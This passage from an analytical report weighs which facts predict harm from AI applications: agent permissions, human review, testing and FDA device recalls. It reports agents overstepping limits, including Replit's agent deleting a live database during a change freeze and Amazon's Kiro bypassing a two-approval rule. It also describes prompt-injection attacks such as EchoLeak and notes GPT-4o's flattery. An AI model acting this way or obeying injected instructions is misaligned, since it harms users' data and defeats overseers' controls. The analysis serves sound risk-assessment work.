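Willison's cases can't show that the combination raises the rate of harm, because he collected them as examples of it. Most were also demonstrations by researchers, who reported the flaws so that the companies could fix them. How the attack works is better evidence, because an attacker can't use an agent to send data out if the agent has no way to do so.

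People can also attribute too much harm to this combination of permissions. Agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, hold all three, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports that the software reached hundreds of thousands of deployments within weeks. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network for such agents, exposed the records of more than 32,000 of them, including private messages, because a database was wrongly configured. That could have happened to any website. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists a case from March 2026 in which an internal agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. The entry's title mentions bad advice but no outside attack.

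The danger of a combination also depends on the defences around it. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent against 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Willison's August 2026 account, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in "auto mode", in which software decides whether to allow the agent's actions. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks like these is very probably below 0.4%. But each scenario was tried ten times on average, and if repeated attempts on a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials and the limit is about 4%.

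Real attackers can also try scenarios that weren't in the test. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and suggested that malicious software packages might be one way past the defenses. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, is more cautious and restricts outgoing network requests. Prompt injections can still reach the model, but attackers have a much harder time getting data out.

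### How many risky combinations are real

The best measurement of permission combinations comes from a study of *skills*, add-on packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 skills from a public registry and used text-matching to label what each could do, such as read files or send data over the internet. They defined ten forbidden combinations of these abilities. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched at least one combination on their own. The other 651 matched none, but 47,075 of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills (22%) matched at least one.

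Most of these matches were false alarms. A person checked 200 of them with help from two language models. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18% of matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). This is the permission check's precision in detecting plausible routes to harm, not harm itself. For the most common combination, reading files and sending data out, only 2 of the 20 matches checked were real risks.

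Precision was low partly because the text-matching was crude and could flag a skill that only mentioned an ability. If developers described their products' permissions accurately, there would probably be fewer false alarms. But many harmless products also need these permissions. About 70% of the skills could send data out, and 46% could read files. Permissions are therefore more useful for deciding which applications to examine than which to refuse.

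The study also shows that reviewing add-ons one at a time can miss risky combinations, since every risky pair consisted of two skills that had each passed review individually. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) likewise argues that a harmless data source and a harmless destination can together allow a transfer of protected data. OpenAI's plugin labels describe each tool separately, so somebody still has to check what all of a user's tools can do together.

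### What investigators need, and what a developer knows beforehand

A reviewer could also start from the information investigators need after an agent has caused harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The paper uses "cognitive" for visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

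The framework has been applied to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. The table uses EchoLeak to separate the information a developer could put on a form from the information only a record of the event would contain.

| Kind of cause | In EchoLeak | Available before launch | Available only afterwards |
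|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Copilot's surrounding software didn't stop the malicious input or the harmful output | Model version, standing instructions, filters | How each component behaved during the attack |
| Contextual factors | An attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read | Tools, permissions, permitted sources | The email itself, the user's request, the state of each tool |
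| Cognitive errors | Copilot may not have distinguished the hidden command from a real request, or may have obeyed it anyway | Results of earlier tests, at most | The model's reasoning and actions |

The facts in the third column describe how an attack could happen, but they don't include the attacker's email. A form can therefore be used to identify a vulnerable agent, but not to predict whether anyone will attack it. The form also needs to cover what the agent is permitted to do, not just what it can access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling what it is authorised to do there. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made the machine unusable without any attacker being involved.

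Public incident databases contain almost none of this information. Ezell and colleagues found that they lack activity logs, system details and information about tools, so researchers can't use them to compare agents with different permissions. Providers may not keep the information for long either. Anthropic normally keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detects a violation, and some customers have agreements under which it stores nothing. If an ordinary case comes to light after 60 days, the most useful evidence may be gone. How long a developer keeps logs probably doesn't predict harm, but it affects whether anyone can later find out which design features contributed to the harm.

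### Whether the model's name adds anything

Hoffmann argues that harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with how capable a model is. This claim is based on the many incidents that involve simple, single-purpose systems, rather than on harm rates calculated for different levels of capability. Outsiders usually can't identify the model behind an incident, and 48 of the 200 incidents Hoffmann sampled had too little information to tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a system to do harm.

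Experiments show large differences between models, even within the same family. Wang and colleagues gave several models the same request to download and run a program, with the same pairs of skills installed. Of the three models from Anthropic's Claude family, Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. A separate test measured whether other companies' models agreed to the request. One Qwen model agreed in all nine trials and another in one of nine.

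Even knowing the exact model version isn't enough to predict harm. In another set of trials, with abstract descriptions of skills and a wider range of requests, Sonnet 4.6 attempted a forbidden action in 10 of 27 trials and Haiku 4.5 in 4, so which model appeared safer depended on the test. *AgentTrap* (2026) adds that the same model may behave differently depending on the software people use to access it. A model can also change under the same name, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made it excessively flattering.

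Wang and colleagues also separated the effect of the model from that of the skills by giving six models the same harmful request and changing only which skills were installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair of skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills. The risky pair made the harmful action possible, but it didn't make the models more likely to comply. The requests were openly harmful, so these trials are better evidence about misuse than about prompt injection.

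A reviewer has some reason to ask for the exact model and the software around it, especially if test results exist for that combination. The label "retrieval" is less useful. It means that a system looks up documents and adds them to the text the model receives, but the documents could be a company's own handbook or emails from strangers. Suppose 1,000 applications use retrieval and 800 of them read outside content, while another 1,000 don't use it and 300 of those read outside content some other way. If 3% of applications that read outside content cause harm and 1% of the rest do, regardless of whether they use retrieval, the harm rates will be 2.6% with retrieval and 1.6% without. Retrieval would appear to predict harm, with a rate ratio of about 1.6, but it would tell a reviewer nothing more about the risk if they already knew which applications read outside content.

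Nobody has published that comparison for retrieval or model family using real applications. The necessary lists are beginning to exist. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), for instance, covers 31,132 skills and records which of them include executable scripts, but it measures vulnerabilities found by a scanner, not harm to anyone. Technical lists will also leave out organisational causes. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents and traced many of them to poor organisational decisions and failures to comply with the law, which a developer wouldn't mention when describing the system's design.

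## Whether a human check predicts less harm

A developer can limit the damage from a faulty system by having a person check its output before it affects anyone. OpenAI listed a human in the loop among its safeguards in 2020, and the EU will require human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers will therefore often report on review forms that a person checks the output. Whether this predicts less harm depends on how many errors the person catches, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't include that information.

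### Four levels of human involvement

The OECD's framework for classifying AI systems has four levels of autonomy. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) turns them into rules for coding incidents, based on who stood between a system's act and the people it harmed. The examples below use an invented system that handles benefit claims.

| Level | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
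| Human support | A person acts, using the system as a tool | A caseworker decides the claim after asking the system to summarise it |
| Human in the loop | A person approves or carries out each output before it takes effect | The system recommends a refusal, and a caseworker accepts or rejects it |
| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene | The system refuses claims while a caseworker monitors the refusals |
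| Human out of the loop | The system acts, and nobody reviews the act or can stop it | The system refuses claims, and no caseworker sees them |

The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. If a user reads a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, chooses to follow it and is harmed, the case counts as having no human in the loop. An organisation counts as the human in the loop only if someone there reviews each case. A bank that automatically freezes every account above a certain fraud score therefore has no human in the loop, even if its staff chose the threshold.

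A reviewer could usefully borrow both rules. Without them, the developer of almost any chatbot could say that a human checks every output.

### How much a check can change

Srivastava and Sah divide the expected loss from each decision into three parts:

Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and automation) × severity

Expected harm depends on how often the system makes an error, how likely an error is to cause harm, and severity, which is the average loss when harm occurs. The likelihood that an error causes harm depends on how automated the process is. A human check is meant to reduce that likelihood by stopping errors before they take effect.

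A developer can truthfully write "yes, a human reviews it" whether the reviewer catches half of a system's errors or a tenth. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong, and 90% of those 2,000 errors would cause harm without a check. There would be 1,800 harms without a reviewer, 900 with one who catches half of the errors, and 1,620 with one who catches a tenth.

Srivastava and Sah measure automation on a scale from 0 to 1 rather than as a yes or no. They score a system on who decides, how hard it is for a person to override the system, and how slowly people detect failures, then take the highest of the three scores. A system whose outputs a person must approve gets 0.5 for who decides. If staff can easily override it (0.2) but errors take months to come to light (0.9), its overall score is 0.9, close to that of a system with no reviewer. Taking the highest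 score prevents a developer from offsetting slow detection with a formal approval step. But the paper gives no scale for converting a delay of ten minutes, for example, into a score, so two assessors could easily disagree.

### Harm that the formula misses

The formula assumes that harm occurs only after a failure, so it leaves out misuse. An image generator that produces a convincing fake nude has worked as its user wanted, so the formula gives an expected loss of zero. Srivastava and Sah could count such an image as a failure, but the failure rate would then depend on who the users were as well as on the system.

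Human involvement offers little protection when the person involved is the one causing the harm. Someone who makes a fake nude and posts it is using the system as a tool, so this would probably count as "human support", the level with the most human control. The fake Indonesian dating agency also had human operators, who read messages and pressed victims for money. A reviewer therefore needs to know whose interests the human check serves.

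The formula also leaves out errors that the reviewer introduces. In the example, the system gets 98,000 decisions right. If the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of those, that adds 980 errors, and if 90% of them cause harm, it adds 882 harms. Catching half of the system's errors prevents 900 harms, so reviewing all 100,000 decisions would reduce the total only from 1,800 to 1,782.

Srivastava and Sah also assume that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, since companies may test highly automated systems more carefully. Developers could also test a system less carefully if they rely on a reviewer to find mistakes. If they release a version with a 4% error rate instead of 2%, a reviewer who catches half the errors will leave 1,800 harms, the same number the 2% version would have caused with no reviewer.

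### Knight Capital and the invented lender

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012 the firm deployed software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff halted the system. Srivastava and Sah work backwards from that loss to conclude that the probability of failure was about 0.98 per deployment. They set the chance of harm given failure at 0.9 and the severity at $500 million, their estimate of the most the firm could have lost.

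The formula gives an average over many deployments, but Knight lost $440 million in a single one, so that conclusion doesn't follow. If Knight had deployed software 100 times in similar conditions and this was the only failure, the probability of failure would be about 1% and the expected loss per deployment about $4.5 million.

The paper also estimates that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83%, to about $74 million, assuming that only 15% of failures would then have caused harm. It estimates that better testing would have cut the loss to $45 million, assuming a failure rate of 10%. Because the 15% and 10% figures are assumptions, the case can't show that oversight would have worked, or that it would have worked better than testing.

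The same problem affects the paper's second example, a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. The system makes an error in 3% of them, and each harm costs $50,000. With minimal oversight, 85% of errors cause harm, or 25.5 harms a month, compared with 15%, or 4.5 a month, with human review. The review saves $1.05 million a month and costs $100,000.

Those savings depend on the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of errors, although they look only at approvals above $10,000. If they caught less than about 22%, the review would cost more than it saved.

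Srivastava and Sah acknowledge this and leave the empirical test to future work. They want a large set of incidents, a count of all the deployments those incidents came from, and a failure rate measured separately from the harm that follows. Measuring the failure rate separately requires either tests with known error rates or logs of *near misses*, meaning errors that someone caught before they took effect. They suggest getting the data from the organisations that use the systems.

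### What incident studies say about autonomy

Several teams have coded how autonomous a system was when it caused harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* describe a three-level scheme, from systems that operate without oversight to those that only make suggestions to a person. Srivastava and Sah overlook this scheme when they list the database among those that don't record automation.

The schemes define autonomy differently, however. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies each of 695 incidents as low or high autonomy. Low autonomy means the user takes part in every step, and high autonomy means the agent leads while the user delegates, approves or observes. These definitions and those of Allmendinger and colleagues give opposite results when applied to two invented cases.

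| | Allmendinger and colleagues | Wang, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's user follows its harmful advice | Human out of the loop | Low autonomy |
| An employee approves an agent's command, which exposes customers' data | Human in the loop | High autonomy |

A finding that "autonomous systems cause more incidents" could therefore be true under one scheme and false under the other, even with identical incidents.

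Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 12 ways in which the interaction between a person and an agent broke down, and all 12 occurred at both low and high autonomy. Keeping a person involved therefore doesn't rule out any of these failures, but the finding doesn't show how common each one is. What people could do about a failure changed with autonomy. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out afterwards.

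*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) covers the 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to May 2026. Perez set aside 80 for developing the method and 187 in which AI was incidental, then analysed the remaining 1,213, using two language models to label them.

| | Incidents | Share in which something stopped the system |
|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic (returns an output, or reacts to a momentary condition) | 883 | 18% |
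| Assistive (helps a person decide) | 210 | 23% |
| Agentic (acts over several steps with limited supervision) | 120 | 32% |

The last column shows only how often somebody or something interrupted the system. It doesn't measure safety, because every incident in the table involved harm or near harm. The small number of agentic incidents doesn't show that agents are safer either, because nobody knows what share of systems in use were agentic. Perez also warns that autonomy was among the codes on which the two models agreed least.

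In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system wasn't stopped, someone could have stopped it. Perez's count of ways to stop a system includes legal powers as well as switches, so not all of these incidents involved an inattentive reviewer, but they do show that people who can intervene don't always do so.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) comes closest to comparing agents that need approval with agents that don't. For each record, it notes whether harm or another bad outcome occurred or was only shown to be possible.

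| | Assistant | Approval needed | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Share with a realised outcome | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Share after adjustment, full catalogue | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

Most of the pattern in the second row comes from how the records were made, so it is weaker evidence for human approval than it looks. Of the 25 records of agents that needed approval, 23 were research demonstrations or security flaws reported by researchers, which rarely involve a realised outcome. Of the 59 records of fully autonomous agents, 33 came from real use or safety failures, which usually involve one.

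The last row adjusts the percentages to give every group the same mix of record types. It uses a larger set of records, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those above it, but they no longer rise steadily with autonomy. The adjusted figure for agents that needed approval is very uncertain, because in the smaller set it would depend on only two records from real use or safety failures.

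Allmendinger and colleagues coded 9,001 incidents from three databases under one set of rules, which could eventually support a better comparison. But they used the incidents to study company filings, and incident counts at each level would still lack a denominator.

### Experiments with people and AI

Experiments avoid the missing denominator because the researchers know how many errors they showed people. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI performed better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

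Combining a person with an AI usually beat either alone when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations also tended to reduce performance on decisions and do better when creating content. Most human checks on a disclosure form concern decisions.

These experiments predate current models, so they are now a poor guide to how well AI performs. The pattern may still hold, and if so, improvements in AI will have made human checks more likely to do harm on many tasks. But the experiments measured average performance, and a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if they reliably catch the errors that would kill someone or put an innocent person in jail.

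Human checks sometimes fail because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct reading about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%.

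Those percentages are close to the *catch rate*, the share of a system's errors that the checker stops, which a reviewer would want to know. At the least experienced group's rate, about 1,440 of the 2,000 errors in the earlier example would still cause harm, compared with about 970 at the most experienced group's rate. This is only illustrative, because mammograms differ from other decisions and people may be less alert when errors are rarer than they were in the experiment. But all the participants were trained radiologists, so a form that said "a qualified radiologist reviews every image" would have been true of each group.

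Catch rates may also change after launch. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But if doctors lose skill by relying on AI, a human check that worked in a pilot could get worse as its users come to trust the system.

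### Supervised and driverless cars

Driving seems to offer a natural test of human supervision. A car with driver assistance steers and brakes while a human "on the loop" watches the road and must take over when necessary, whereas a driverless car has nobody at the wheel. Since 2021, US companies have had to report certain crashes involving either kind of car.

Mengesha and colleagues could use these reports to calculate the falling crash rate described earlier for driverless cars because they had an estimate of the distance driven. Most of those crashes damaged property and didn't injure anyone. Calculating a similar rate for driver assistance would require the number of miles people drove with it switched on, which the crash reports don't include.

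*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) leaves Tesla incidents out of its analysis of autonomous cars because a human was supervising the car in every one. It suggests comparing autonomous cars with driver assistance in future work.

Even with mileage data, the crash rates of driverless and supervised cars would not be comparable, because companies must report fairly minor driverless crashes but generally have to report a driver-assistance crash only if it is more serious, for instance if someone died or an airbag deployed. Suppose driverless cars had 5 reported crashes per million miles and supervised cars had 2. If only 1 in 5 of the driverless crashes met the stricter rule, the comparable rates would be 1 and 2, and supervised cars would look worse, even though the reported rates would suggest that supervision prevents 60% of crashes.

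That reversed result would not show that supervision causes harm. A company usually removes the driver only when it trusts the system, and often only on roads it knows well, so supervised systems may be less capable or face harder conditions. Forms for other applications have the same problem. If reviewers insist on a human check for the applications that worry them most, those applications may cause more harm than the rest even if every check helps.

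Individual crashes do show that a person assigned to supervise a system may not be supervising it. Perez describes a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under a white lorry that its cameras hadn't distinguished from the bright sky, killing the driver. In 2023 the US regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their automatic steering. The cars stayed on the road and received a software update from Tesla that added restrictions and more alerts to keep drivers attentive.

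### Telling a working check from a nominal one

No one has published rates of harm for otherwise similar applications with and without a human check, so knowing only that an application has one should carry little weight in predicting harm. A reviewer can learn much more by asking how much time the checker has for each case, how often they override the system, whether they have the authority to stop it, and what measured share of its errors they catch.

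A person who works 1,600 hours a year and reviews 100,000 decisions has about 58 seconds for each. That may be enough to spot a wrong postcode, but it isn't enough to reread a twenty-page application. The time available per case is better for ruling out a careful check than for confirming one, because reviewers may not use the time they have.

The override rate is the share of outputs that the checker changes or rejects. If 2% of 100,000 outputs are wrong, a perfect checker will override 2%, and one who overrides 0.1% can catch at most a twentieth of the errors. A higher rate is hard to interpret by itself. A checker who overrides 1% might catch half of the errors without overriding any correct decisions, or might choose outputs at random, stopping about 20 errors and spoiling about 980 correct decisions.

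A checker has the authority to stop a system if they can halt it without first persuading someone else and the system can't bypass the check. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon could have truthfully told a reviewer that it required two approvals, even though Kiro was able to bypass them.

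How quickly someone can stop the system also matters. Knight Capital lost almost $10 million a minute on average, so if the losses had been steady, halting the software after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million. A reviewer could ask who can stop the system, how long that takes, and when someone last tried it.

The most informative detail about a human check is its measured catch rate, the share of errors the checker catches. A company can measure this by adding known errors to the checker's queue without identifying them. If the checker catches 100 of 200, the true catch rate is probably between 43% and 57%. Catching 10 of 20 also gives 50%, but the range is about 30% to 70%, too wide to distinguish a fairly good check from a poor one. The planted errors must resemble real ones, because a checker who spots every absurd mistake may still miss plausible ones. The company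 should also count how often the checker rejects correct outputs, and repeat the test after launch in case the checker's attention or skill declines.

The developer may not have these figures. A company that sells a hiring tool can build an approval button, but the employer decides how many applicants each recruiter must review in an hour. Srivastava and Sah suggest that the developer should be mainly responsible for how often a system fails, and the deployer for whether failures turn into harm. A provider that reviews only the developer would have to get the most useful facts about the human check from the deployer, or set requirements for the check as a condition of use.

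## Whether prior testing and the developer's record predict harm

A reviewer can also ask whether the developer tested the whole product on realistic cases before launch, and whether the developer's earlier products caused trouble. AI medical devices in the United States provide unusually good evidence about testing and some about developers' records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, publishes a list of those it has authorised, including the many with no known problems. It also publishes summaries of the evidence companies submitted before authorisation, and a record of recalls. This lets researchers compare devices that were recalled with those that weren't, which incident databases don't allow.

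### Clearance and recall

Nearly all AI medical devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k) clearance. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a similar device already legally on sale, and it generally doesn't have to run a clinical trial. The stricter route, premarket approval, requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and works for its intended use.

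*Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* explains that manufacturers usually start recalls voluntarily, and that a recall removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules. A recalled device may therefore stay in use with a software fix. According to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026), a Class I recall means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, while Class II generally means a risk of temporary or reversible harm. Device makers started between 736 and 865 recalls a year from 2020 to 2024.

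### Two studies of nearly the same devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to recall records and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recall events. Seventy-nine of the events (43%) came within a year of authorisation, and 109 were due to diagnostic or measurement errors.

The researchers classed a device as lacking clinical validation if the FDA's summary reported neither a test on existing patient data nor a trial with new patients. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for these devices as for validated ones (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from other companies (2.4 to 14.6). The researchers adjusted both figures for medical specialty and for whether the FDA authorised the device before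 2020.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | With a recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices without a study had about three times the recall rate of those with one, and devices with missing information about whether a study existed were recalled almost as often. If the same held for other AI products, a reviewer could treat a blank answer about testing much like a "no".

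The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent, because both teams started from the FDA's list and must have examined many of the same devices and recalls. The ratio is also based on few recalls. Five more among the 505 devices that had a study would have lowered it from 3.0 to 2.2.

Medical specialty was a poor predictor of recall. Using a statistical model, Ren and colleagues estimated that, among devices not yet recalled, radiology devices were recalled at 1.5 times the rate of devices in the reference specialty (95% credible interval 0.84 to 5.20). But 4.3% of radiology devices had a recall, compared with 6.2% of all other devices, so whether radiology looks risky depends on which devices it is compared with.

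In the same model, the estimated hazard for devices with missing study information was 1.39 times that for devices with a study (0.84 to 3.52). The model's predictions imply a ratio of about 1.3 for devices with no study. These associations are much weaker than the raw percentages suggest, partly because the model is designed to shrink uncertain associations towards zero. It was fitted to data with only 43 recalls and more than 30 candidate variables.

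The model also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after launch. Poor testing can let through a fault that users report before the company recalls the device. In that case, adjusting for the reports removes part of the effect of poor testing. A reviewer also won't have those reports before launch. The true predictive value of the testing question is probably between the model's figure and the raw ratio of 3.

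### Hardware as a hidden cause

Whether a device included hardware predicted recall better than testing did. Companies had recalled 29 of the 239 devices that combined software with hardware (12.1%) and 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1%). Scanners and analysers can fail in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Lee and colleagues don't list hardware among the factors they adjusted for, so it could explain some of their result.

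An odds ratio of 2.8 has an E-value of about 5, so to explain the whole association, a hidden cause would need to be about five times as common among unvalidated devices and also multiply the risk of recall by about five. Hardware meets the second condition, with a ratio of nearly 6. The lower end of the confidence interval is 1.6, which has an E-value of about 2.6, so a weaker hidden cause could make the result compatible with no effect.

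Based on the figures that Ren and colleagues published, hardware alone could explain the observed recall rates only if about 54% of the devices without a reported study contained hardware, compared with about 5% of those with one. A difference that large seems unlikely. If the shares were 40% and 16%, hardware would produce a ratio of recall rates of about 1.7, and testing or something else would have to explain much of the observed 2.9.

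The cause matters less to a reviewer who only wants to know where to look. The table turns each fact into a question on a form and applies it to the 903 devices.

| Reviewer flags devices that | Flagged | Recalls caught | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report no clinical study | 398 | 30 of 43 | 70% | 7.5% |
| Contain hardware | 239 | 29 of 43 | 67% | 12.1% |

The hardware question identifies almost as many recalls as the other question, with far fewer false alarms. Neither question would justify refusing a device, because at least 88% of the devices each one flags had no recall.

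A regulator deciding whether to require testing needs to know whether it prevents recalls. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers on the first study, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The association is consistent with that, but it could also arise because careful companies both run studies and build better products. In that case, requiring a careless company to run a study would help only if the study found faults and the company fixed them.

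### What a recall measures

The association with stock-exchange listing is the larger of the two that Lee and colleagues found, and the harder to interpret. They suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. But listed companies may sell more units, which gives a fault more chances to appear, and they may have better systems for handling complaints.

Suppose two devices have the same fault, which appears once in 10,000 scans. A large company's device performs 100,000 scans a year, so the fault will appear about ten times. A small company's device performs 2,000, so the fault has about an 18% chance of appearing at all that year. The large company is much more likely to find the fault and recall its device, although the two devices are equally safe. Listed companies made 53% of the devices in the study and accounted for 99% of recalled units, but calculating a recall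 rate would require knowing how many units each company had sold.

A recall can be a sign of good conduct, because the company has looked for a fault and acted on it, while a company that ignores complaints may go years without a recall. The outcome in these studies therefore depends on how faulty a device is, how much people use it, and how willing its maker is to admit a problem.

### More testing, more recalls

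*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that, across US medical devices in general, those on the stricter approval route were recalled more often, though one might expect fewer recalls if testing prevented them. Devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of devices with 510(k) clearance, and 7.3 times the hazard of a Class I recall. After nine years, 32% of the approved devices had a recall, compared with 13% of the cleared ones.

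This is probably because the FDA reserves the stricter route for devices that can do the most damage, such as those that keep people alive. Like human checks, testing can look useless or harmful if only the riskiest products require it.

It is fairer to compare devices that took the same approval route. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35% had had a serious recall, typically more than two years after approval. Most features of the devices and their trials had no significant association with recall, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026).

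There were some exceptions. Class I recalls, the most serious kind, affected 33% of devices whose main study had no comparison group, 12% of those whose study used a comparison group from another time, and 6% of those whose comparison group was treated at the same time. This suggests that devices with better evidence have fewer Class I recalls, although with so many features tested, some would look significant by chance. Serious recalls were also more common when the FDA had required a further study after approval (40% versus 23%), presumably because the FDA required one when it was already worried about the device.

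This study is the strongest evidence against relying on pre-launch testing, but it doesn't contradict the two AI studies. Every device in it had a main clinical study, so it compares stronger evidence with weaker evidence, while the AI studies compare some evidence with none. The devices were also mainly implants and other treatments, where a fault may take years to appear, but the main trials typically followed patients for six to nine months.

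### Reports of injuries and malfunctions

Injuries are closer than recalls to what a reviewer wants to prevent. The FDA keeps a database of reports about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched it for 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 (*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, 2025).

Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of these reports (63%). According to the paper, this doesn't show that the two are unsafe, because nobody knows how often people used them and their makers may be unusually diligent about reporting. About 91% of the reports describe malfunctions. Only two are classed as deaths, and in both the reporter indicated that the device hadn't caused the death. An injury report about a heart-scan product involved an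 analyst's mistake.

The database also has no good way to record some of the errors that matter most in AI. Suppose a program tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and 30 of them have it. The program greatly overstates the risk, but no single patient's result proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Finding the error requires comparing all 100 predictions with the outcomes, but the FDA's system collects reports one event at a time.

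Ren and colleagues linked their 903 devices to the same database and to safety notices that manufacturers published in 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had neither a report nor a notice. Recalls and reported problems are therefore quite different measures, and a predictor of one may not predict the other.

Where reports of usage problems existed, they were associated with recalls. Of the 31 devices with such reports, which included people using the software in ways the manufacturer hadn't expected, 12 were recalled. The estimated hazard ratio was 3.33, with an interval from 0.97 to 10.71, which just includes 1, or no effect. A developer can't report usage problems on a form before launch, because nobody has used the product yet. Some of the association is also nearly circular, since European safety notices announce corrective action and may describe the same fault as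 the American recall.

Neither study used these reports to compare injuries from devices with and without clinical testing, so the evidence for asking about testing comes from recalls.

### When the parent product has a bad record

The 510(k) route links each device to older, similar devices, called predicates, so researchers can check whether recalls recur among related devices. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) compared devices whose predicate had a Class I recall with matched devices whose predicate did not. The first group had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall themselves (3.6 to 11.4).

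A device's own recall history seems to matter too. Of 156 devices with a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021, 44 (28%) had also had an earlier one. Dubin and colleagues estimated that about 1% of 510(k) devices have a Class I recall within nine years, so earlier recalls are far more common among these devices than among devices in general. Some of the repeat recalls may be for a single problem that the company failed to fix the first time.

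*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) covered 35,176 devices, 11.4% of which were recalled. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher than devices whose predicates had none. But only 0.8% of devices, or about 280, cited such predicates. If roughly a fifth of these were recalled, flagging them all would catch fewer than 60 of the 4,007 recalled devices, a sensitivity of about 1.5%. Predicate recalls are a good reason to examine a device closely, but their absence is only weak evidence that a device won't be recalled.

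An AI application can similarly inherit faults from the model, add-on or earlier product its developer builds on. The device studies give a reason to ask about the history of those components. But the studies concern the record of a design, and a device's predicate can belong to a competitor, so they don't establish whether a company's record predicts harm from its next product.

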